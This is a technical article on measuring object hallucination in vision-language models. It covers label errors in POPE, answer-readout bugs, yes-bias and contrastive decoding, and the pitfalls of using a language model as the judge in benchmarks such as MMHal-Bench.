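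Correcting the labels does not make the questions harder. Neuhaus and Hein point out that many models still answer more than 90% of both kinds of question correctly, and they recommend pairing POPE with a benchmark that uses more difficult absent objects.

### Harder absent objects

They recommend the benchmark DASH-B. To build it, *DASH* (Augustin, Neuhaus and Hein, 2025) searched for real images in which models report an object that isn't there. One part of the method generates artificial images that mislead a model, then uses them to find similar real ones. The search, run on PaliGemma-3B and two LLaVA-NeXT models for 380 kinds of object, found about 950,000 real images that produced this error.

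DASH-B contains 2,682 images covering 70 kinds of object. Half of the images contain the object asked about, and the other half come from the search. The table compares how often four models correctly answered "no" about absent objects. The RePOPE figures are averages over the three splits, calculated from Neuhaus and Hein's counts.

| Model | RePOPE | DASH-B |
|---|---|---|
| InternVL2.5-26B | 86% | 57% |
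| InternVL2.5-78B | 96% | 50% |
| Ovis2-4B | 95% | 31% |
| PaliGemma-3B | 97% | 26% |

All four models confirm at least 97% of the present objects in DASH-B, so they can recognise the objects but also report them where they are absent. The models also rank differently on the two benchmarks. Ovis2-4B has the highest F1 on RePOPE but ranks 13th of 18 models by accuracy on DASH-B, while InternVL2.5-26B ranks tenth on RePOPE and second on DASH-B. A model's ability to reject a typical absent COCO object therefore poorly predicts how it handles an image that strongly suggests an absent object.

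Augustin and colleagues selected the images in DASH-B for being misleading, so the percentages do not estimate how often a model hallucinates in ordinary use. The selection may also put PaliGemma-3B at a disadvantage, since it was one of the models used to search for the images. That cannot fully explain the low scores, because Ovis2-2B was not used in the search and rejects only 27% of the absent objects. The best model on the project's leaderboard, OpenAI's GPT-4o mini from 2024, rejects 77%. The leaderboard has no results for models from 2026, so it is unclear how much of this difficulty remains.

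### How the program reads a "yes"

Even with a perfect answer key, the evaluator needs a rule, called the readout, for deciding what counts as a "yes". In *Token-Set Choice Confounds POPE*, Jayakumar and Thilak (2026) found that two readouts of the same LLaVA-1.5-7B run gave F1 scores of 82.2% and 76.1% on POPE's adversarial split.

A language model writes text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step it gives every token in its vocabulary a score and, in the simplest setting, writes the highest-scoring one. An evaluator can let the model write its answer and search the text for "yes" or "no", or skip the text and check whether a "yes" token or a "no" token has the higher score.

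The second approach requires the right tokens. LLaVA-1.5's vocabulary has four tokens each for "yes" and "no", because each word can be capitalized or lowercase, with or without a leading space. The prompt in this test ends with a colon, and the model always continued with a space and a capital letter. The faulty readout compared the lowercase tokens without a space, neither of which the model ever wrote in 9,000 questions.

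The result of this comparison often differed from the written answer. The model wrote "No" 1,644 times on the adversarial split, and the two-token readout counted 924 of those answers as "yes". It counted every written "Yes" as "yes". A readout covering all eight tokens matched the written answers.

| Adversarial split | Eight tokens | Two tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Present object, counted as "yes" | 1,174 | 1,438 |
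| Present object, counted as "no" | 326 | 62 |
| Absent object, counted as "yes" | 182 | 842 |
| Absent object, counted as "no" | 1,318 | 658 |
| Precision | 86.6% | 63.1% |
| Recall | 78.3% | 95.9% |
| Yes-rate | 45.2% | 76.0% |
| F1 | 82.2% | 76.1% |

LLaVA-1.5-7B wrote "No" more often than "Yes", but the last column alone would suggest that it has a strong tendency to answer "yes". The effect was smaller on the other splits, where the two-token readout lowered F1 by 5.4 points (popular) and 3.2 points (random).

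### Readouts on other models

Jayakumar and Thilak then applied four readouts to four more models released between 2023 and 2024. Two of the readouts reused LLaVA-1.5's token numbers. Another looked up the right tokens in each model's own vocabulary, and the last searched the written text. These are the F1 scores on the adversarial split:

| Model | Two LLaVA-1.5 tokens | Eight LLaVA-1.5 tokens | Model's own tokens | Text search |
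|---|---|---|---|---|
| mPLUG-Owl2 | 77.5% | 80.0% | 80.0% | 80.0% |
| InstructBLIP | 70.7% | 81.8% | 81.8% | 66.7% |
| LLaVA-1.6-Mistral | 66.7% | 0.0% | 85.2% | 85.2% |
| Qwen2-VL | 66.7% | 0.0% | 84.6% | 84.6% |

The eight-token readout failed on LLaVA-1.6-Mistral and Qwen2-VL because their vocabularies use different token IDs for these words. The program compared the scores of unrelated tokens and got "no" every time, so there were no true positives and F1 was zero. With the two-token readout, the same comparison gave "yes" on nearly every question, which explains the scores of 66.7%.

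Searching the text can also fail. For InstructBLIP, the text the program retrieved did not begin with the answer, and the search picked up a "yes" from the wrong place on every question.

Errors that produce believable F1 scores, such as 76.1% for LLaVA-1.5-7B or 77.5% for mPLUG-Owl2, are more dangerous than errors that produce exactly 0% or 66.7%, which are easy to spot.

### Effect on published results

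It is unclear how many published results this affects. Jayakumar and Thilak examined six papers that propose ways to reduce hallucination and report adversarial scores for LLaVA-1.5-7B. The papers' F1 scores for the unmodified model range from 73.5% to 82.1%, although the model and split were the same in all six. Five papers report an improvement smaller than the 6.1 points that the readout alone can produce.

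None of the six papers reports its readout, so Jayakumar and Thilak could not tell whether any used the faulty one. Differences in prompts or numerical precision could also explain the range. Their run used the model with its weights compressed to 4 bits, so their 82.2% can't serve as the correct baseline for the other papers. An improvement measured within one paper is still informative if the readout and precision were the same before and after. The risk is greatest when someone compares a new method with a baseline copied from another paper.

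### Checks on labels and readout

POPE scores based on the original labels are not comparable with scores based on RePOPE's corrected labels, even for the same model. The corrected labels no longer have equal numbers of present and absent objects, so always answering "yes" gets an F1 of about 60% instead of 66.7%, and accuracy gives slightly more weight to correct "no" answers.

People who build their own questions can look for bad labels by inspecting the items where nearly all models disagree with the answer key. *Shift-Reliance Alignment* (2026) describes such an audit and estimates an error rate of 5.4% among the POPE labels that the audit does not flag, compared with 0.8% for most of the paper's other question types. Inspecting only the flagged items would therefore miss many of POPE's errors.

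The number of questions also matters, because the name POPE covers several versions. *Mask What Matters* (2026) describes one with 27,000 questions from three image datasets, whereas *RelCheck* (2026) uses 500 questions per split in its evaluation. At an accuracy of 85%, the margin of error is about ±3 points with 500 questions and about ±1.3 points with the full 3,000. In the readout audit, LLaVA-1.6-Mistral had an F1 of 87.2% on the first 500 adversarial questions and 85.2% on the whole split. A two-point gain on a small subset may therefore come from the choice of questions.

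A paper or its code should state the exact rule for reading answers as "yes" or "no", including how it treats answers that contain neither word. *Instruction Lens Score* (2026) counts a response as "yes" if it contains "Yes" and as "no" otherwise. Under that rule, "There is a chair" counts as "no", and a model that declines to answer is marked correct whenever the object is absent. Evaluators should report how many answers contained neither word, because a low number rules this problem out.

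Jayakumar and Thilak recommend a trial run of 100 questions with the exact prompt, to see which tokens the model writes first. The trial has to be repeated whenever the prompt format changes. When they switched LLaVA-1.6-Mistral from LLaVA-1.5's format to its own, F1 on the 500 questions fell by only one point, but the yes-rate dropped from 55% to 41%. They also recommend publishing the model's answer to every question, so that other researchers can apply a different readout or a corrected answer key without rerunning the model.

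## Separating better sight from a changed habit of saying yes

A yes/no score depends both on how well a model tells present objects from absent ones and on how readily it answers "yes". On a balanced set such as POPE, a model that always answers "yes" gets 50% accuracy and an F1 score of 66.7%. A model that always answers "no" also gets 50% accuracy, but its F1 score is zero, even though it never hallucinates an absent object. A method can therefore improve a score just by changing how often the model says "yes".

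### The decision threshold

For each question, the model gives "yes" and "no" a score, and the difference between them is the margin:

margin = score of "yes" − score of "no"

Under greedy decoding, the model always writes the highest-scoring token, so it answers "yes" when the margin is above zero. A general preference for "yes" works like a constant added to every margin, regardless of the image, which is the same as lowering the threshold at which the model says "yes".

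A hypothetical model has margins of 4, 3, 1, −0.5 and −0.8 for five present objects, and 0.5, −1.5, −2, −3 and −4 for five absent ones. The table shows its results with four different constants.

| Constant added | Present objects confirmed | Absent objects confirmed | Yes-rate | Accuracy | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 2 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 20% | 70% | 57% |
| 0 | 3 of 5 | 1 of 5 | 40% | 70% | 67% |
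| +1 | 5 of 5 | 1 of 5 | 60% | 90% | 91% |
| +2.5 | 5 of 5 | 3 of 5 | 80% | 70% | 77% |

Accuracy ranges from 70% to 90%, although the model's perception is the same in every row. Making a model say "yes" more often raises its accuracy if it says "no" too often and lowers it if it already says "yes" too often.

Real models can lean toward either "yes" or "no". LLaVA-1.5-7B answers "yes" to 39% of the questions on POPE's random split for COCO, but to 54% on an adversarial split built from GQA, another image dataset. *Energy-Guided Decoding for Object Hallucination Mitigation* (2025) reports that the yes-rate generally rises from the random to the adversarial split, and that it is already high when the model gets no image. The high rate without an image suggests a habit of saying "yes". The rise between splits could happen without one, because absent objects that are harder to rule out produce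 more wrong "yes" answers even if the model's threshold for saying "yes" doesn't change.

The tendency to say "yes" persists in some newer models. *VaPR* (2025) found that fine-tuned versions of Qwen2-VL and Qwen2.5-VL favoured "yes" on NaturalBench, a test of paired images and questions. After further training on preferences between answers, the models said "no" more often than "yes". The paper attributes this change to better perception, but the models could also have learned a new habit of saying "no".

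### Reversing the question

One way to look for such a habit is to negate the POPE questions, as Yan and colleagues did. The table shows four of their models, all from 2023.

| Model | Accuracy, original | Accuracy, negated | Yes-rate, original | Yes-rate, negated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiniGPT4-Llama2 | 54.8% | 46.3% | 88% | 82% |
| Otter | 66.1% | 46.1% | 76% | 80% |
| MiniGPT4-Vicuna-7B | 54.8% | 49.7% | 20% | 18% |
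| Qwen-VL-7B | 79.1% | 50.0% | 33% | 2% |

The first three models answered "yes" about as often as before, even though every correct answer had changed. Yan and colleagues take this as evidence that the first two models have a fixed preference for "yes" and the third has one for "no".

Difficulty with negation could produce much the same result. A model that overlooked the negative word would repeat its original answers, so its yes-rate would stay the same and its accuracy would be 100% minus its original accuracy. For MiniGPT4-Llama2, that would be 45.2%, close to the 46.3% in the table.

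The negative wording seems to have pushed Qwen-VL-7B towards answering "no". If the model had only overlooked the negation, its accuracy would have dropped to about 21% and its yes-rate would have stayed near 33%. The yes-rate instead fell to 2%, which a constant preference for "no" does not explain on its own. An ambiguity in English may have contributed, since "no" in reply to "Is there no dog in the image?" can mean that there is no dog.

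The collapse was also specific to these questions. When Yan and colleagues negated AMBER's yes/no questions, Qwen-VL-7B's yes-rate rose from 19% to 22%, but its accuracy still fell from 76% to 44%. The test shows that a good POPE score can depend heavily on wording, but it doesn't show how much of the drop comes from habit. Measuring how much comes from habit requires questions whose correct answer changes without a negation, such as the same question about two different images.

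### Contrastive decoding

Much of the argument about yes-bias concerns contrastive decoding, a family of methods that aim to reduce hallucination without retraining the model. The model runs twice, once normally and once with a handicap, and the method subtracts part of the handicapped run's scores from the normal ones:

new score = original score + α × (original score − handicapped score)

The constant α, usually 1, sets the strength of the subtraction. The subtraction should remove guesses and keep whatever depends on the image, because a model that cannot see the image clearly is expected to rely on what is likely in text. Suppose the kitchen model has written "a bowl, two cups and a", and scores "knife" at 3.0 and "cat" at 2.8 for the next word. With a blurred image, the scores are 2.9 and 1.0. With α at 1, "knife" becomes 3.1 and "cat" becomes 4.6, so the model now names the cat, which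 is in the image.

The methods differ in how they handicap the model. Visual Contrastive Decoding (VCD) adds noise to the image, Instruction Contrastive Decoding (ICD) adds a misleading instruction, and Self-Introspective Decoding (SID) keeps only the least important parts of the image representation. Most also apply a plausibility constraint, which discards any token whose original probability is below a set fraction, often a tenth, of the top token's probability.

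Yin, Si and Wang (2025), in *The Mirage of Performance Gains*, argued that the POPE gains of these methods are unrelated to hallucination. They ran LLaVA-1.5-7B using greedy decoding, with and without VCD. The last two columns of the table can be calculated from the accuracy and yes-rate, because half of the questions are about objects that are present in the image.

| | Accuracy | Yes-rate | Present objects confirmed | Absent objects confirmed |
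|---|---|---|---|---|
| COCO random, greedy | 87.1% | 39.2% | 76% | 2% |
| COCO random, VCD | 88.6% | 46.4% | 85% | 8% |
| GQA adversarial, greedy | 80.9% | 54.0% | 85% | 23% |
| GQA adversarial, VCD | 78.0% | 63.3% | 91% | 35% |

VCD made the model answer "yes" more often on both sets. This raised accuracy where the model had answered "yes" too rarely and lowered it where the model had answered "yes" too often. Even on COCO, where the score improved, the model confirmed almost four times as many absent objects as it did without VCD. This agrees with Si and colleagues, who found that VCD reduces omissions but increases fabrications.

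The gain on COCO may also be less useful than it looks because the original labels may reward a method for moving the yes-rate towards 50%. With Neuhaus and Hein's corrected labels, the true share of "yes" on the random split is about 42%, so some of the apparent preference for "no" may come from errors in the original labels.

Yin and colleagues traced the shift towards "yes" to the noisy-image run that the method subtracts. In that run, the model answered "yes" to only 28% of the COCO questions because the noise hid objects. Subtracting a run that leans towards "no" pushes the result towards "yes". In one example, noise made LLaVA-1.5-7B report fewer objects rather than invent more. It wrongly counted four uncut pieces of fruit in the clean image, then three, two and none as the noise increased.

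*Lost in Contrast* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar effect on a third answer, "unknown". A model is usually more likely to answer "unknown" when its image is distorted, so the subtraction suppresses that answer even when it would have been correct.

### Fake fixes and a single constant

To test their explanation, Yin and colleagues built two methods that could not improve how well the model perceives images. The first added "Answer Yes if possible" to the prompt. The second changed the answer to "yes" whenever the probabilities of "yes" and "no" were close. On COCO's random split, the first reached 87.6% and the second 89.6%, compared with 87.9% for SID and 88.6% for VCD. On the larger LLaVA-1.5-13B, both scored higher than SID and VCD.

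A different problem affects comparisons that use sampling, where the model draws each token at random according to its probability. In one example, the model gave "no" a probability of 91.2% and "yes" 8.8%, so sampling would produce "yes", the wrong answer, about one time in eleven. The plausibility constraint discards "yes" because 8.8% is less than a tenth of 91.2%. The constraint therefore makes the output more like greedy decoding, even without any contrast.

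Yin and colleagues say that the constraint explains nearly all of the gain over sampling. This holds on GQA's adversarial split, where the constraint alone raised accuracy from 75.1% to 76.3% and VCD reached 76.4%. On COCO's random split, the constraint alone raised accuracy from 83.6% to 85.4%, while VCD reached 87.8%, with a yes-rate about seven points higher. The threshold shift probably matters more there.

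Bendre, Gupta and colleagues (2026) tested the threshold explanation in *Rethinking the Effectiveness of Contrastive Decoding in Mitigating Hallucinations in MLLMs* by replacing the contrastive adjustment with one constant for all 9,000 of POPE's COCO questions. The table gives LLaVA-1.5-7B's accuracy, including its accuracy when the constant was each method's own average adjustment.

| | Actual method | Method's average used as a constant |
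|---|---|---|
| VCD | 85.04% | 86.48% |
| ICD | 85.04% | 84.93% |
| SID | 85.89% | 86.43% |

Greedy decoding scored 85.49% without adjustment and 86.86% with the best constant, +0.84, added to the log-odds of "yes". That constant multiplies the odds of "yes" by about 2.3 on every question, regardless of the image.

The 86.86% slightly overstates how well the constant works, because Bendre and colleagues chose it for its accuracy on these same questions. The averages in the table don't have this advantage, since calculating them requires no answer key. For VCD and SID, the average did better than the actual adjustments, so varying the adjustment from question to question made the answers worse overall.

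Bendre and colleagues also examined the questions to which the model had answered "yes". For each method, they measured the probability that it pushed a random wrong answer away from "yes" more than a random correct one, with 50% meaning no relation. VCD scored 52%, ICD 64% and SID 69%. VCD pushed 96.5% of the wrong answers further towards "yes". SID's adjustments therefore contain some information about the image, though not enough to beat a constant on POPE.

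### Do captions improve?

A preference for "yes" cannot explain a change in captions, so captions are a separate test. Yin and colleagues captioned COCO images with LLaVA-1.5-7B, using greedy decoding throughout. VCD raised CHAIR-s from 21.6% to 25.4%, and SID to 24.9%.

Bendre and colleagues included two models from 2025 and compared sampled captions with greedy ones. These are their CHAIR-s results:

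| | LLaVA-1.5-7B | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | InternVL3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sampling | 57.4% | 31.2% | 33.5% |
| Sampling with VCD | 57.2% | 28.8% | 33.5% |
| Sampling with SID | 51.8% | 29.6% | 33.2% |
| Sampling with the constraint only | 53.4% | 23.5% | 29.7% |
| Greedy | 50.0% | 22.8% | 29.4% |

On the two newer models, the constraint did better without the contrast than with it, and greedy decoding had the lowest score on all three models. Bendre and colleagues then replaced the contrastive adjustment on LLaVA-1.5-7B with random noise of similar size. CHAIR-s fell from 57.2% to 51.4% when noise replaced VCD's adjustment and stayed about the same when it replaced SID's.

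CHAIR's word-matching errors affect these numbers, and the paper reports no caption lengths or coverage for them, so some of the differences could come from shorter captions. The noise result is still hard to reconcile with the claim that VCD's adjustment removes hallucinated objects.

### The case for the methods

Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *CONCOR*, accept that POPE scores can reward a shift towards "yes", but show that the criticism doesn't apply equally to every contrastive method. They reported the two kinds of answer separately:

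| | Present objects confirmed | Absent objects confirmed | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| No contrastive decoding | 74.4% | 8.1% | 83.1% |
| VCD | 76.6% | 10.4% | 83.1% |
| ICD | 72.9% | 7.0% | 82.9% |
| SID | 78.3% | 8.9% | 84.7% |
| AvisC | 76.0% | 7.0% | 84.5% |

With AvisC, which alters the image representation based on the model's attention, the model answered "yes" more often for objects that were present and less often for objects that were absent. Adding a constant to the model's score for "yes" could not produce both changes, because it would move both rates in the same direction. SID has the highest accuracy, but it also increased "yes" answers for absent objects, so such a shift may account for part of its gain.

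Chen, Li and colleagues then removed "yes" and "no" from the task. For each of 2,000 COCO images, the model had to choose the object in the picture from five options. The four wrong options included objects that often appear in similar scenes. Accuracy on the questions with one correct option was as follows:

| | LLaVA-1.5-7B | LLaVA-1.5-13B | InstructBLIP-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No contrastive decoding | 71.1% | 87.2% | 47.2% |
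| VCD | 69.2% | 85.1% | 41.2% |
| ICD | 77.5% | 87.7% | 41.7% |
| SID | 81.5% | 93.0% | 50.1% |
| AvisC | 83.1% | 91.0% | 71.3% |

VCD reduced accuracy on all three models, which supports the critics, but SID and AvisC raised it on all of them. On LLaVA-1.5-7B, AvisC's adjustment favoured the correct object over the wrong ones in 98% of questions, compared with 42% for VCD. Tripling the strength α raised AvisC's accuracy to 87.2% but lowered VCD's to 63.3%.

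This is good evidence that some contrastive methods use information from the image, but it isn't conclusive because models can also be biased toward options in certain positions, a multiple-choice counterpart of yes-bias. All the models in this test are from 2023, and picking one object from five is easier than writing a description without errors.

Developers of new methods still present POPE gains as evidence. In *When Looking Is Not Enough*, Cao, Zou and colleagues (2026) propose LaSCD, which subtracts scores taken from one of the model's intermediate layers instead of running the model a second time. They report that it raises LLaVA-1.5's average POPE accuracy from 79.8% to 87.2%, while VCD reaches 82.3%. They give accuracy and F1 for POPE but no yes-rates.

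The 79.8% baseline in the LaSCD comparison also looks low. Yin and colleagues found that LLaVA-1.5-7B averaged 80.2% with sampling and 84.8% with greedy decoding across three image sources. If the 79.8% comes from sampling, greedy decoding alone would beat VCD and several other methods in the comparison, and LaSCD's lead over the baseline would shrink from 7.3 points to about 2.3.

The stronger evidence for LaSCD comes from captions. LaSCD lowered CHAIR-s from 50.0% to 40.6%, while average caption length stayed at about 100 words and coverage rose slightly, from 77.1% to 77.6%. Neither a changed habit of saying "yes" nor shorter captions could produce that result. In the same test, VCD lowered CHAIR-s only to 48.6%.

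### Reporting both kinds of error

The easiest remedy is to publish the yes-rate next to the score. *HallusionBench* (2023) subtracts the share of questions whose correct answer is "yes" from the model's yes-rate, and also reports what share of the wrong answers were "yes". *System-Mediated Attention Imbalances Make Vision-Language Models Say Yes* (2026) uses the same difference as its most direct measure of yes-bias, on six benchmarks whose prompts come in near-identical pairs with opposite answers.

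A yes-rate close to the true share of yes answers does not prove that a model is accurate, since wrong answers in both directions can cancel out. On COCO's random split, VCD brought the yes-rate closer to 50%, but the model also said yes to more absent objects. Separate error rates for present and absent objects show this and take no extra work to calculate.

If a test has unequal numbers of questions whose correct answers are "yes" and "no", accuracy can be calculated separately for each group and then averaged. *Q-Bench+* (2024) does this because "yes" is correct for 62% of its questions, so a model that always answered "yes" would score 62% without the averaging and 50% with it. POPE is already balanced, so averaging doesn't change its scores, and a model can still score higher just by becoming more or less willing to say "yes".

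### Scores without a threshold

The area under the curve (AUC) is a threshold-free score calculated from the margins instead of the answers. It is the share of all pairs of one present and one absent object in which the present object has the higher margin. In the invented example above, this is true of 23 of the 25 pairs, so the AUC is 92%. It stays the same whichever constant the evaluator adds, so a method that only shifts the threshold does not change it.

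Computing AUC requires the model's token scores, which many commercial services do not provide in full. The evaluator also has to read the right tokens, and reading the wrong ones can distort POPE results. Users receive answers rather than margins, so a model with an excellent AUC can still give them a wrong "yes" for many absent objects if its threshold is badly placed. Where the scores are available, tuning a constant for the unmodified model on separate questions gives a fairer baseline for a new method.

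### Pairs of questions

Another remedy is to ask two questions with opposite answers and give credit only if both are right. HallusionBench has a score of this kind, and VideoHallucer does the same for video. Under this scoring, a model that always answers "yes" or always answers "no" gets zero, and one that guesses "yes" with probability p gets a pair right with probability p × (1 − p), which is at most 25%.

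In tests by Cao and colleagues, LLaVA-1.5 answered 41.5% of HallusionBench's questions correctly, but it got both questions right in only 8.1% of the question pairs. LaSCD raised the pair score to 13.8%, and VCD raised it to 11.4% while slightly lowering accuracy on single questions. All three pair scores are below the 25% expected from random guessing, which suggests that the model often gave the same answer to both questions.

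Pairs take more work to write, and one wrong label affects the scoring of two questions. If 5% of labels are wrong, independently of one another, almost 10% of pairs contain an error. The score also depends on the model's threshold for answering yes. A model with margins of +5 for a present object and +2 for an absent one answers yes to both and fails the pair, but subtracting 3 from both margins would let it pass.

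### Counting errors only after recognition

Mousi, Dalvi and colleagues (2026), in *Once Correct, Still Wrong*, count an error only if the model has accepted the true statement about the image. Each of their 9,990 items combines a picture from the Middle East or North Africa with one true statement and two plausible false ones, and the model judges each statement separately. Their rate is the share of items with at least one accepted false statement, among the items whose true statement the model accepted:

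rate = (true statement accepted − all three judged correctly) / true statement accepted

The aim is to separate hallucination from a failure to recognise what the picture shows. The table gives results for English and average results for two Arabic dialects. The last column is calculated from the two before it.

| Model | English: true accepted | English: rate | Dialects: true accepted | Dialects: rate | Dialects: all three correct |
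|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 93% | 10% | 88% | 17% | 73% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 94% | 19% | 93% | 32% | 63% |
| Fanar-Oryx | 94% | 12% | 71% | 15% | 60% |
| AIN | 93% | 14% | 97% | 79% | 20% |

Mousi and colleagues warn against judging a model by this rate alone, because a model can keep it low by rejecting nearly every statement. Fanar-Oryx has a lower rate than Qwen3-VL-32B in the dialects, but it also rejects far more true statements.

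AIN has the opposite problem. It accepts 97% of true statements in the dialects, but it also accepts most false ones, so accepting a true statement is weak evidence that it recognised anything. With the same pictures, its hallucination rate was 79% in the dialects but only 14% in English. Asking it to justify each answer afterwards lowered the dialect rate to 43%. Both results suggest that much of the 79% comes from how the model handles the language and the prompt, not from what it can see.

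The share of items on which a model judges all three statements correctly is harder to inflate, because accepting or rejecting every statement gets no credit. But this measure depends even more on accurate labels. A language model wrote the statements, and in a manual check of 15% of the items, two people agreed only 78% of the time on whether the image supported a statement.

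## Letting a language model grade the answer

Many questions about a picture, such as what colour a fire hydrant's cap is or where a photograph was taken, have no yes/no answer, and a list of nouns is not enough to grade the replies. A reply may be one word or a paragraph. A judge model can grade any of these replies, but its scores depend on how the evaluator sets it up.

The evaluator chooses which model and version to use as the judge, what the judge is given (a reference answer, a list of objects, the image, or some combination), and what it returns (a grade, a verdict on the whole answer, or a verdict on each claim).

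### How MMHal-Bench works

MMHal-Bench has 96 questions, 12 for each of eight types. The types are object attributes, objects that are not in the image, comparisons, counting, spatial relations, the surroundings, full descriptions, and a mixed group that includes reading text. One question asks whether the jam on a slice of bread is strawberry, although the bread has no jam.

Sun and colleagues took the photographs from the validation and test sets of OpenImages, a public image collection, and wrote new questions so that models would not have seen them in training. They designed the questions to make LLaVA-13B, a 2023 model, hallucinate. The results therefore don't estimate how often models hallucinate in ordinary use, and the questions put LLaVA-13B at a disadvantage. It hallucinated in 84% of its answers, the highest rate among the 11 models in the original comparison.

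The judge was GPT-4, which at the time accepted only text through its public interface. It received the names of object categories in the image, the question, an answer written by a person and the model's answer. The prompt defined hallucination as information "not present or implied in the image or previous conversation" and gave five worked examples. GPT-4 had to write a short explanation and then choose a rating:

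| | No hallucination | Hallucination |
|---|---|---|
| Very informative, with good analysis or reasoning | 6 | – |
| Very informative | 5 | 2 |
| Somewhat informative | 4 | 1 |
| Not informative | 3 | 0 |

The benchmark reports the average rating and a hallucination rate, which is the share of answers rated below 3.

The average mixes two qualities, so it can improve while hallucination gets worse. Training on human feedback raised the average of Sun and colleagues' 7B model from 1.76 to 2.05, but its hallucination rate also rose, from 67% to 68%. The 60% improvement they reported on MMHal-Bench must refer to ratings, because no hallucination rate in their results is 60% below another.

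*ReWEIGH the Evidence* tests PAI, a method that increases a model's attention to the image, on LLaVA-1.5-7B. PAI lowered the hallucination rate from 51% to 44%, but the average rating also fell, from 2.76 to 2.28, and the model's score on MM-Vet, a test of general ability, fell by almost half. PAI therefore seems to have made the answers less useful, which the hallucination rate alone would not show.

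Sun and colleagues report that GPT-4 agreed with human judgements 94% of the time on whether answers from LLaVA-13B and IDEFICS-80B contained a hallucination. GPT-4 found hallucinations in 84% and 61% of the two models' answers, respectively, so a judge that always answered "hallucination" would have agreed with people roughly 70% of the time. GPT-4 did much better, but the 94% figure covers only two models from 2023 and only the verdict on hallucination, not the rating of informativeness.

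### Judging without the image

A text-only judge can check an answer only against what the text mentions. A worked example in the MMHal-Bench prompt shows the problem. The object list for a beach photograph reads "Fashion accessory, Mammal, Dog, Umbrella". The human answer adds the beach, a rope, some people and a clear sky. The model's answer places the dog near the water, and the example marks this as a hallucination on the grounds that the image contains no water.

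Neither text indicates whether there is water, so a judge could reach that verdict only by assuming that anything they omit is absent. But later in the prompt, Sun and colleagues warn that the human answer may be incomplete and ask the judge to be cautious. GPT-4 may therefore accept or reject a true detail that the texts omit, depending on which part of the prompt it follows.

In *RLHF-V*, Yu, Yao and colleagues (2023) concluded that the annotations were too incomplete for GPT-4 to detect hallucinations reliably. They therefore used only its ratings of informativeness and had people judge whether each answer contained a hallucination. The human judges found hallucinations in 30 of the 96 answers from OpenAI's GPT-4V, and in 50 each from LLaVA-1.5, Qwen-VL-Chat and the team's own model.

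In *Understanding Alignment in Multimodal LLMs*, Amirloo, Fauconnier and colleagues (2024) checked 96 of GPT-4's ratings while comparing two models and disagreed with 21 of them. GPT-4 had accepted some hallucinations, rejected some correct answers, and often underrated how helpful an answer was. They therefore created a version of the evaluation in which GPT-4o also receives the image, with the same prompt and scale.

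They used both versions to rate LLaVA-1.6-7B and nine variants of it that had been trained further. The table shows four of these ten models. DPO trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers. Mixed-DPO adds pairs that the model generates during training, and Online-BDHS creates the worse answers by hiding most of the image from the model.

| | GPT-4, text only | GPT-4o with the image |
|---|---|---|
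| Unmodified model | 2.95 | 2.75 |
| DPO | 3.16 | 3.07 |
| Mixed-DPO | 2.83 | 3.10 |
| Online-BDHS | 2.80 | 2.99 |

The unmodified model came fourth out of ten with the text-only judge, ahead of six trained variants, but ninth with the judge that was also given the image. Most of the training therefore appeared to harm the model under the first judge and to help it under the second.

These differences depend on only a few answers. If the judge changes its verdict on an answer from "no hallucination" to "hallucination" but still considers it equally informative, the rating drops by three points, or by four if it was a 6. Four such changes among 96 answers lower the average by about 0.12, which is the gap between the unmodified model and Mixed-DPO under the text-only judge. Amirloo and colleagues disputed five times as many ratings in their check.

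Amirloo and colleagues found that the version with the image was closer to human judgement. However, they changed the judge model and gave it the image at the same time, so the comparison doesn't show how much either change mattered. The new judge also favoured methods they were proposing, including Mixed-DPO and Online-BDHS.

### Changes of judge model

OpenAI has since withdrawn gpt-4-0314, the version of GPT-4 that MMHal-Bench originally used, so researchers have had to choose other judges. Huang, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *SHIELD*, used what they call the latest version of GPT-4. *ReWEIGH the Evidence* used GPT-4.1 mini, a smaller OpenAI model, in a version from April 2025. Both judges were text-only, and both papers rated LLaVA-1.5-7B:

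| | Average rating | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|
| *SHIELD*, unmodified model | 2.21 | 70% |
| *SHIELD*, with the paper's method | 2.65 | 61% |
| *ReWEIGH the Evidence*, unmodified model | 2.76 | 51% |
| *ReWEIGH the Evidence*, with the paper's method | 2.78 | 49% |

The unmodified model in one paper beats the improved model in the other. The 19-point difference between the two baselines is larger than the improvement either paper reports.

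Sampling could explain much of the gap, so the judge may not be the main cause. Huang and colleagues sampled the model's answers, whereas the baseline in *ReWEIGH the Evidence* always chose the most likely token. That paper also tested Visual Contrastive Decoding with sampling, and the model then scored 2.16 with a hallucination rate of 66%, close to Huang and colleagues' baseline.

Another comparison does suggest that GPT-4.1 mini grades more leniently. It gave a 7B version of LLaVA-1.6 an average of 3.84, whereas Amirloo and colleagues' text-only GPT-4 gave the 34B version 3.50, and the much smaller model is unlikely to have answered better. This is weak evidence, though, because the two papers may have generated the answers differently.

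To isolate the effect of a new judge, an evaluator would have to have the old and new judges rate the same saved answers with the same prompt and information. None of the comparisons above does this. Until someone does, MMHal-Bench scores from papers with different judges are not comparable.

It helps if a paper names the exact version of the judge, as *ReWEIGH the Evidence* does, because "the latest version" will soon mean a different model. That paper also sets the judge's temperature to 0, which makes its output less random, and gives an answer 0 points if the judge's reply contains no valid rating. A formatting error by the judge therefore counts as a hallucination by the model. The same rule applies to every method, but a judge that often breaks the format would inflate all the hallucination rates.

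Even with a fixed judge, 96 questions give imprecise results. At a hallucination rate of 50%, the margin of error is about ±10 points. Each question type has only 12 questions, so one changed verdict moves the rate for that type by more than eight points. Newer models also make few of the errors that the questions were meant to provoke. GPT-4.1 mini marked only 15 of Qwen2.5-VL-7B's 96 answers as hallucinated, which leaves little room to measure an improvement.

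### Other ways of grading

Huang and colleagues also had GPT-4o grade image descriptions separately for correctness and detail, each from 1 to 10, which avoids mixing accuracy with informativeness. Their method raised LLaVA-1.5's correctness grade from 4.9 to 6.2 and its detail grade from 5.0 to 6.1, so the better accuracy does not seem to have come from saying less.

GPT-4o graded four descriptions of the same image together, one from each method. A description's grade may depend on the other three, so it can't safely be compared with a grade from another paper. The prompt told GPT-4o to ignore the order of the descriptions, but changing the order and averaging the grades would be more dependable.

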